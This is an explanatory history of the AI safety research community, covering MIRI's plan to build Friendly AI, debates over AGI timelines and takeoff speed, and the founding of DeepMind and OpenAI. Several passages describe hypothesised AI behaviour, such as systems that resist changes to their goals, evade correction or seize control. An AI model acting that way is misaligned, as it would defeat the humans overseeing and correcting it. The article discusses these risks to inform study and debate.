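# How the AI safety research community organised itself and why short timelines divided it

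## What were AI safety researchers trying to do, and why did short timelines divide them?

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Broadly, it covers ordinary malfunctions, such as a medical program misreading a scan, and deliberate misuse, such as automated fraud. Since about 2000, however, one community has focused on the larger danger that people will build machines more capable than themselves, lose control of them and suffer a catastrophe, perhaps even extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this work to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and treats AI ethics as a separate tradition. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits mainly worried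 about such catastrophes now has a near-monopoly on the phrase "AI safety".

The worry goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also outdo them at designing machines, so that each generation would build a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would be dangerous depends on what the machines would do with their abilities, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how later writers argued that it would be. Bostrom held that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater ability would not by itself bring kinder aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro held that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to its aims. If both are right,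 a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might work against the people trying to correct it. Bostrom's example was a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory.

This argument assumes that advanced systems will consistently choose whatever best serves a fixed goal. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and that it is unclear whether very capable machines would.

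### The vocabulary

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. An aligned system can still make mistakes in pursuing them. Some researchers also use the word to cover the question of which goals are worth pursuing. The glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, is compatible with this broader use because it refers to "human intentions, values, or norms".

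Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, as a system that matches or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Forecasters also use different thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, often predicts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

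Timelines are a person's estimates of when AGI, or some milestone close to it, will arrive. "Short" timelines put it years rather than decades away, though the cut-off has moved. Timelines can change quickly. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away; by October 2026 he put it at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Because people have different milestones in mind, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, advises asking "time until what?" before comparing two people's dates.

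Takeoff is AI's passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last years and give governments time to react, while a fast one might last months or less. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if AGI arrives sooner. First, if each small improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI will come later and progress after it will also be slower. Second, AI systems can improve software faster than factories can produce more chips, so an early takeoff, driven mostly by software, would probably be faster than a late one.

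Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, while safety research tries to make them less dangerous. The two are hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes the question of whether progress on safety requires advancing capabilities. Much of the mistrust within the field comes from this overlap and from the fear of a race, in which developers hurry because each expects another to reach AGI first.

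### The people and organisations

A handful of organisations and two overlapping communities are central to this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, became the main home of mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would behave. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied threats to humanity's survival until it closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 across all its causes, mostly alongside the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three companies set out to build AGI with its dangers in mind: DeepMind, which Google bought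 in 2014; OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, as the *Timeline of AI safety* records. The rationalist community grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason better and often wrote about AI. The effective altruism movement uses evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good, and many of its members decided that reducing the risk from AI was one of them.

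People moved easily between these groups. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for a 2024 ethnography. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would come to think alike. Insiders also wrote much of the history. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

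### Why a date changes a strategy

Members of this community broadly agreed that AGI could be disastrous. They disagreed about what to do, partly because useful work takes time and they had different views of how much time there was. An example with invented numbers shows how much the expected date of AGI alone can change what a reasonable person chooses to do.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two research programmes. A theory programme needs 15 years and has a 0.6 chance of producing a method that works. An empirical programme, which runs experiments on existing AI systems, needs 5 years and has a 0.3 chance. Each is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. Each programme's chance of being useful is therefore the chance that it finishes in time multiplied by the chance that it works.

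Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years and a 30% chance within 15. She scores the theory programme at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the empirical programme at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so she funds theory. Ben puts the chances at 50% and 90%. He scores theory at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the empirical programme at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so he funds experiments. They agree about the research itself, so their choices differ only because they expect AGI at different times.

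Now suppose that alignment is harder than either of them thought, and that the empirical programme's chance of working is 0.05.

| | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 15 years | Theory | Empirical (0.3) | Empirical (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| Ben | 50% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Ben's ranking flips back to theory, but both scores are low. He may decide that money is best spent on delaying AGI. If a campaign to slow AI development could cut the chance of AGI within 15 years from 90% to 60%, the theory programme's score would rise from 0.06 to 0.24, which is higher than the empirical programme's score even before the bad news. So his strategy depends not only on his timelines but also on how hard he thinks alignment is and whether he thinks anyone could bring about a delay.

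The example may undervalue slow research, because it counts an unfinished programme as worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a half-built theory could direct the work of future AI systems, which might finish it quickly. That would raise Ben's score for theory, but it would also require him to trust AI systems with some of the safety work before anyone has solved alignment.

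The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reasoned in much the same way in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Since most of the risk was apparently 25 to 35 years off, he thought specialised research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately rather than later, because it could so easily address the wrong problem. Recruiting people or working out which direction to take might be worth ten times as much early on. He also suggested, though he was unsure, that some research has to proceed in stages, each building on the last, and so can't wait until the final years, however many people join in.

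Researchers' advice depended partly on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It concluded that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced systems. That conclusion also relied on the judgement that the companies were not on track to align such a system. A reader who accepted the date but expected alignment to be easy would have little reason to support a pause.

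Both beliefs are in dispute. Mother Jones contrasted the AI Futures Project's alarm with OpenAI data showing only a small increase in how fast the company's models were improving. It also noted that recent gains had come with huge spending, including on computing power, that might not continue. On difficulty, Forethought suggests that current AI systems may be unusually safe because developers first train them on human writing, which gives them a deep grasp of human values.

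Forethought also warns against planning only for the earliest date AGI might arrive. It estimates that efforts to stop AI systems from seizing control have the most effect if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, while efforts to improve the world that follows have the most effect if it is more than 10 years away. The timeline to plan for also depends on what a person can contribute. An experienced researcher can start right away, but a funder with billions may need years to find enough good projects. Outreach to school pupils makes little sense if AGI comes in 2027 and much more if it comes in 2045.

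Some people recognised that the difficulty of building safe AI mattered well before anyone expected AGI within a few years. In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, argued in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* that the choice of strategy depended heavily on how hard it would be to build a Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's name for a superintelligence designed from the start to benefit humanity. He wrote that people seemed barely clever enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if they were also clever enough to build a safe one. He preferred to make people smarter first and try to delay serious AI projects in the meantime. The post drew the obvious reply that economic and political pressure might produce dangerous AI within a few decades, before a smarter generation had grown up.

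### Four responses

Disagreements over dates and difficulty, and over who could be trusted, produced four broad responses.

- Build AGI first, and carefully. If someone is going to build it, the builders should be people who take the danger seriously. Dai's objections of 2011 have lasted well: the attempt spurs competitors, its ideas leak to less careful groups, and the careful group may itself build the dangerous system by accident.
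- Influence those who build it, by joining the companies, advising governments or testing models from outside. This suits short timelines, since it needs no new theory and no new company. It depends on the builders being willing to listen when safety costs them something.
- Solve the underlying theory before anyone needs it. This response appeals most to people who think alignment is hard and AGI distant, though the argument for handing unfinished work to AI researchers gives it a place in shorter forecasts.
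- Slow or stop the work. Delay gives every other kind of safety research longer to succeed, but it has costs of its own. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, because a superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from dangers such as engineered pandemics. A pause might also let powerful computer hardware pile up, so that progress would be more abrupt when it resumed.

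The groups that formed around these responses were loose camps. Few had anything like a membership, and people combined the responses or moved between them as their estimates changed. The Singularity Institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a Friendly AI, and its staff turned to theory only later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI around 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, an independent nonprofit. By November 2026 he was on OpenAI's board and publicly calling, in a personal capacity, for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

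## Who started the field, and why did they plan to build AGI themselves?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, began as an attempt to make AI arrive sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it on 27 July 2000. MIRI now describes their goal on its history page as accelerating progress towards AI smarter than humans.

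The institute adopted a plan that Yudkowsky (2000) had announced on New Year's Day in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wanted open-source AI development to start an AI industry, and he set a target date of 2010. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own design until "it can decide what to do next". The founders were willing to leave that decision to the machine because they assumed that a mind smarter than people would also be more moral.

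### From a faster AI to a Friendly one

Yudkowsky gave up that assumption in stages. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the change between 2000 and 2003. In September 2000 he declared large parts of his plan obsolete. The following spring he announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute was starting to urge Friendly AI on other projects. In June, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how a machine's psychology would probably differ from a person's, and how designers could use their control over those differences to make the machine benevolent.

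The institute still planned to build AGI itself, and stated this purpose on its tax forms until 2006. In 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI development, and cancelled it two years later. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other radical technologies, that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. According to Timelines Wiki, he also mentioned a book on rationality that would attract talent. His later essays on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong did much to attract such talent.

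In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the finished AI should follow what he called coherent extrapolated volition. It would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The programmers would not write in their own values, partly to address the worry that a few people in one office would be choosing everybody's future.

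### The case for building it

The plan rested on the belief that the first self-improving AI would be powerful enough to dominate every other influence on the future. In an appeal for support, MIRI (2014) argued that people who want to help future generations must therefore do so largely through the technical design of that AI. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, compared the situation to launching a probe to colonise distant solar systems just before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. Nothing that people did on Earth would affect those systems unless it changed what was in the probe.

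This is a reason to care about the first superintelligence, but it does not show who should build it. Yudkowsky supplied two more premises in October 2013, at a meeting with sceptical members of the effective altruism movement. One was that nobody else was dealing with the problem. In its appeal, MIRI estimated that perhaps fewer than five people worldwide worked full-time on Friendly AI. The other was that safety has to be in the design from the beginning. In the edited transcript that MIRI (2014) published, he said that many parts of a Friendly design could use any method that works, but that nobody could add such a design to a large system already built without one. He therefore had little hope of handing a set of results to some unrelated AGI project decades later, and he told the meeting, "So our mission: just go do it."

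He had another reason for keeping research and construction together. That August, in a LessWrong thread titled *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success*, he wrote that people who expected to build AGI would have to confront the hardest problems, while people who saw themselves as ethicists with a duty to lecture others would be very unlikely to do so.

Muehlhauser was more cautious. He published a version of the argument that the philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested to him, without necessarily endorsing it. Its premises are that the future of humanity is roughly all that matters, that this future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else, and that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make that development go well. The conclusion is that there is a strong presumption in favour of doing the research. Muehlhauser thought the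 third premise was the most doubtful. Even if every step holds, the argument supports doing the research, and somebody else could still build the AGI.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

The argument also depended on the first superintelligence leaving everyone else behind. If many projects advanced together, no single design would settle the future. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias, which the Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. They used the word "foom" for the event in dispute, a very fast takeoff by a single AI. They later collected the posts in a book, along with the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

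Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a fairly small change in design seemed to have made an enormous difference. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago, yet humans have science and spacecraft. An AI could also redesign itself, which evolution could not do, and set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

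Hanson drew on economic history, in which growth had sped up sharply with farming and again with industry. He thought that AI might bring another jump, after which the economy could double in weeks or months. But the gains from the earlier jumps had spread, as innovation came in many small pieces that people copied and traded. He attributed much of the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which lets each person use what others have learned. He thought an AI would also need a vast stock of knowledge, and would do better by exchanging knowledge with others than by working alone.

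A simple model with invented numbers shows why this mattered so much to the institute's plan. Two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and each AI takes a year to double its ability for the first time. How far ahead the first project is in ability then depends on how long the later doublings take.

| Each doubling takes | Leader reaches 1,024 times its starting ability after | Rival's ability at that moment |
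|---|---|---|
| half as long as the one before | just under 2 years | about 4 times |
| the same time | 10 years | about 724 times |
| twice as long as the one before | 1,023 years | almost 1,024 times |

In the first case, a six-month lead makes one project more than 250 times as capable as its rival, so whoever chose its goals has in effect chosen them for everyone. In the second, the leader is 1.4 times as capable, and in the third it has almost no advantage. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed settling the question in a similar way, with each side writing down the returns it assumed on investment in intelligence and then saying which curves the historical record ruled out.

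The institute made weaker claims in its more academic writing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond human ability. Hanson could have accepted much of this claim about speed, but the plan also needed one project to keep its lead.

Later events have partly supported each of them. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games, as evidence that a simple design could do without a large amount of human knowledge. Hanson replied that one board game showed little about general intelligence. General learning methods have since gone much further than Hanson expected. But the strongest systems have come from companies that spend billions and have competitors close behind them, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a small team with a decisive insight.

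### Two critics: Goertzel and Karnofsky

Ben Goertzel, who had served as the institute's director of research, was trying to build AGI himself. In October 2010 he published a blog essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "Scary Idea" was that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel complained that he could not find a rigorous written argument for this, so he pieced one together. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people, and even an AI with roughly human values might drift away from them because those values are complex and fragile. The argument also assumed that rapid self-improvement was fairly likely and that people could do little to stop it.

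Goertzel answered that developers would not pick a mind at random. They would raise an early AGI among people, teach it, and learn about machine ethics by experimenting on systems too weak to be dangerous. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2009 essay on the fragility of value that a machine with every human value except, say, a dislike of boredom might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one pleasant moment. Roughly human values might therefore not be close enough, and good intentions would not fix the errors. Goertzel had a fair point about the missing argument, since Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, which set out the case systematically, came out two years after Goertzel's own essay.

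Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised both the theory and the organisation in a May 2012 LessWrong post explaining why he would not recommend the organisation to donors. He thought an AGI set to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, even if its designers had taken great care, because they could not test the theory behind it before relying on it.

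Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. An agent, in his terms, calculates which action would best achieve some goal and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the result along with the alternatives, and leaves the decision to them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. He thought that AGI might well develop as a tool, which would make the institute's work on safe agents much less important. He also saw little in the staff's record to suggest that they could achieve their goals.

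Yudkowsky replied the following month that nobody could check a plan for curing a disease or running an economy at a glance, as a driver checks a route. He argued that a useful tool would have to choose a few plans out of billions, predict how people would react to them, and decide what to put in the summary. Making those choices would take the same understanding of human wishes that building Friendly AI would require. Others later added an economic objection, that users will let a tool act on its own because waiting for human approval is slow. Developers have since turned systems that predicted text into agents, which supports that objection but does not show that Karnofsky was wrong to think tools safer. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of the problem.

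Karnofsky's organisational complaints persuaded even people at the institute. Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as So8res that the old institute "definitely made some obvious mistakes", and pointed readers to Karnofsky's critique.

### The move to mathematics

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and left rationality training and community building to other groups. In April, MIRI (2013) announced a shift towards mathematical research on Friendly AI.

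One of the first problems shows why mathematics seemed the right tool. An AI that rewrites itself must decide whether to trust its successor. If it accepts a successor only after proving that the successor will act well, it must be confident that whatever the successor proves is true, because the successor will act on its own proofs. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. An AI of this sort therefore cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and researchers looked for ways around this.

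Muehlhauser also had practical motives. Nobody else seemed likely to make technical progress, and he expected that some strategic lessons would come only from trying to design the system. Mathematics attracted more capable people than strategy did and interested academics more.

This programme faced questions at the meeting of 27 October 2013. The visitors were Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there and later a co-founder of Anthropic (MIRI, 2014). Amodei asked whether a vision system built from neural networks would be unfit for a Friendly AI because nobody would understand its inner workings in detail. He expected Google to produce that kind of system within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include such a module, provided that it supplied information and did not choose actions. He worried about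 the parts that set policy or changed the AI's own code.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up and asked why statistical testing could not provide it. Yudkowsky agreed that if draws from a barrel are independent and alike, 1,000 good draws are strong evidence about the next one. But he argued that when an AI becomes superintelligent, its circumstances and its own workings change, so the earlier tests may not apply. Steinhardt replied that a system that broke whenever conditions changed would not work well enough to be much of a threat. Yudkowsky said he wanted to believe that, but human brains were a counterexample because they work and still go wrong outside the conditions in which they evolved.

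### Could a small team know that it was right?

Wei Dai's objection applied even if the mathematics succeeded. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, a 2013 LessWrong post, he argued that any Friendly AI design would contain answers to philosophical questions, and that the machine might make those answers permanent. Philosophers had argued over such questions for centuries and settled almost none of them. Dai asked how one small team could meet the very high standard of proof that the plan required.

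Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, had already argued in defence that one purpose of keeping the team small was to have people able to stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky thought that philosophical problems were not hard in the way that predicting a protein's shape is hard, and that the true answers might fit on a page once the confusion had cleared. Dai pointed out that a short answer can still be very hard to find and harder to justify. He was less afraid that Yudkowsky would fail to solve the problems than that he would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". Shulman's defence works only if the team can tell that something is wrong, and Dai's point was that it might not.

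Shulman doubted that a human team had to solve everything first. In the August thread he argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build AGI within 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems only a little better than humans, running 1,200 times as fast, should do it in under a month. At that speed, 50 years of work would take about 15 days. He said people could restrict the AIs, test copies of them and check their work. Dai replied that such systems would probably be better at making AI more powerful than at philosophy, and that people could check very little of 50 years' work in a month. Shulman still thought MIRI was worth having, though he put its chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe below 10%.

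Since 2004 Dai had objected to MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI, and in late 2025 he argued against it again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. His new argument was that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was careful, because it would never switch the machine on, and reckless if it did. He added that most of the world would have refused to give the team such power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who answered partly as devil's advocate, thought that anyone building a superintelligence, including an international project, would face the same problems, so the only useful question was whether some other course was better. Dai still preferred delay, but Byrnes doubted that the world could hold off for long, and faults in MIRI's plan cannot settle whether it could.

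### How long did the plan last?

In 2026 Dai said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving Friendly AI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for a source and thought Dai was probably overstating. Dai cited MIRI's plan from about 2013 and said he could find no clear retraction until much later. He also recalled that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

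Documents from the early years strongly support Dai. Besides the tax forms, a video posted in 2011 shows Yudkowsky describing his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI (FAI) and then building it. In August 2013 he wrote that success meant "actually constructing an FAI".

In early 2013 Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Muehlhauser, its executive director, had already agreed on bylaws with weaker wording, under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser explained that this was a compromise, because Yudkowsky was more confident than he was that MIRI, or a group like it, should build the AI. At the October meeting Yudkowsky accepted that the project need not be "in MIRI's basement", so long as the project's staff took the danger far more seriously than existing AI projects did. At the time he expected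 a small, like-minded group to build the first superintelligence, while Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would not have to.

The record for 2016 is much thinner. When Soares became director in 2015, he listed his priorities as global coordination and closer contact with academics. A later mission statement, in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, commits MIRI to formal tools that would make AI systems safer "when they are developed", but does not mention who would develop them. Neither text contains or rules out a plan to build AGI.

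Participants in the 2025 discussion remembered MIRI's plans differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembers a plan to make technical progress, build up a research field and improve the judgement of decision-makers. Another participant believed that MIRI had deliberately changed its goal, possibly around 2016. By his account, staff first meant to design an AI that would steer the whole future, and later a limited one that could perform a single pivotal act, after which people could take their time. Taylor remembered talk of possible acts, such as destroying the world's advanced computer chips, but said it was unclear how much power MIRI thought it had. Dai accepted that the goal had changed by 2016 or was changing then. After the discussion, he also withdrew the phrase "take over the world" from his account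 of the 2013 plan.

Dai's claim about 2016 therefore rests on a plan recorded three years earlier, the absence of a retraction, and one person's memory of what another told him. This evidence makes it plausible that some people at MIRI still hoped to build an AGI, but it does not establish that MIRI would have spent a larger grant that way. MIRI kept most of its research confidential in the years after 2017, so published documents are unlikely to settle what its staff intended.

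## Why did people who feared AGI help to found companies that build it?

Between 2010 and 2021, people who shared many of MIRI's fears about AGI helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which aimed to build it. The founders gave different accounts of what they were doing, but all of them included one argument, roughly "better us than someone careless", which has four premises.

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
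2. Whoever builds it first, or is among the first, will have great influence over how it turns out.
3. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise be in front.
4. Our joining in will not bring AGI much closer or make the others hurry much more.

If all four hold, a person who fears AGI has a reason to help build it. MIRI's founders had believed something similar, but they pictured a small team working from a new theory. The three companies used mainstream machine learning, competed for well-known researchers and needed a lot of money, so rivals could see what they were doing and respond.

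Whether a more careful newcomer reduces the overall risk depends heavily on how the leading company responds, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader, left alone, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The newcomer would have a 15% chance of causing one, and it has a 40% chance of finishing first. If the leader carries on as before, the overall risk falls to 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%. But if competition makes the leader cut corners and its own risk rises to 40%, the overall risk is 30% again, the same as without the newcomer. If the newcomer also hurries and its risk rises to 20%, the overall risk is 32%, higher than if it had stayed out.

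### DeepMind

Shane Legg feared AGI before he set out to build it. Around 2000 he worked for Ben Goertzel's company, and he later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. His 2008 doctoral thesis was about superintelligent machines, and he won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Mustafa Suleyman.

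In an interview the following year, Legg named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg wanted to build AGI anyway, more to learn about it than to beat a rival. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought purely abstract work on making one safe would be very shaky. A reader objected at the time that people could study a range of possible designs and check which were safe without trying to build any. Legg also warned that if the mainstream began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start a race to build AGI.

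DeepMind found its first investor through contacts at the Singularity Institute. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, Legg took Hassabis to the institute's Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to Peter Thiel. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the institute's main donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's essays had convinced of the danger, also invested.

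Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, reports that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about Google, but he disliked spending his time raising funds and sold DeepMind to it in 2014. The founders asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. They later spent years seeking more legal independence but did not get it. The Wire's review of the book lists Hassabis's hope for an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN among the period's failed experiments in governing AI.

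### Puerto Rico, January 2015

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought fears about AGI to a much larger audience. In early January the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, brought several dozen people to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Soares and Hanson met DeepMind's three founders there, along with the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, academic computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX.

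Their open letter made a mild request for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and attached a list of research questions. Thousands of people eventually signed it. The letter did not call for a slowdown, and it did not specify who should build advanced AI or on what terms, so people with opposite views about whether to start a company could sign it.

Several participants acted on it within the year. Musk pledged $10 million for research grants a few days after the conference. Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy was taking shape and staff were about to make AI a priority. In December, Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI. Yudkowsky later wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a spirit of cooperation that had only begun to form. But the letter did not bind participants to cooperate, so his judgement depends on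 what he thought the mood in San Juan might have become.

### OpenAI

Musk had been talking to Hassabis for some years. In one exchange, Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

The plan for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. That February he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a May email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

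In June 2015, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk a group of seven to ten researchers, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a foundation that would own the technology. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November, Altman was planning bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

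In public, the founders presented OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which they said might monopolise the most powerful technology in history, whereas a nonprofit would spread it widely. Musk suggested calling it "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, according to emails that Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* described during the 2026 trial of his lawsuit. At that trial, Musk testified that the story began when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", apparently for siding with humans against machines (Fortune, 2026). That is Musk's recollection, given in a case that depended on why he had funded OpenAI. The emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of his motives, and they show that he was preoccupied with DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that its progress was causing him "extreme mental stress".

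The competition began before OpenAI had announced itself. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the new team, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A few weeks earlier, Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought anything near $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

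### Should a careful builder publish its work?

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known criticism, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He imagined two developers. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr Amoral wins any fair race. The only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr Good. If Dr Good then publishes his discoveries, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr Good is still testing.

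Alexander accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and obeyed its users, because the main danger would then be one group hoarding it. He doubted both conditions. Like Yudkowsky in the debate with Hanson, he took human evolution as a sign that takeoff could be fast, and he thought that an AI with a faulty goal might resist correction. He considered one group hoarding AI, the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent, much smaller than the danger of an AI that humans could not control. He pointed out that Microsoft's dominance of personal computers had given way to competition and that governments tend to break up companies that grow too strong. He also thought that even Larry Page ruling the world would be better than extinction. He suspected that the founders knew all this and that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" in a race that had already begun.

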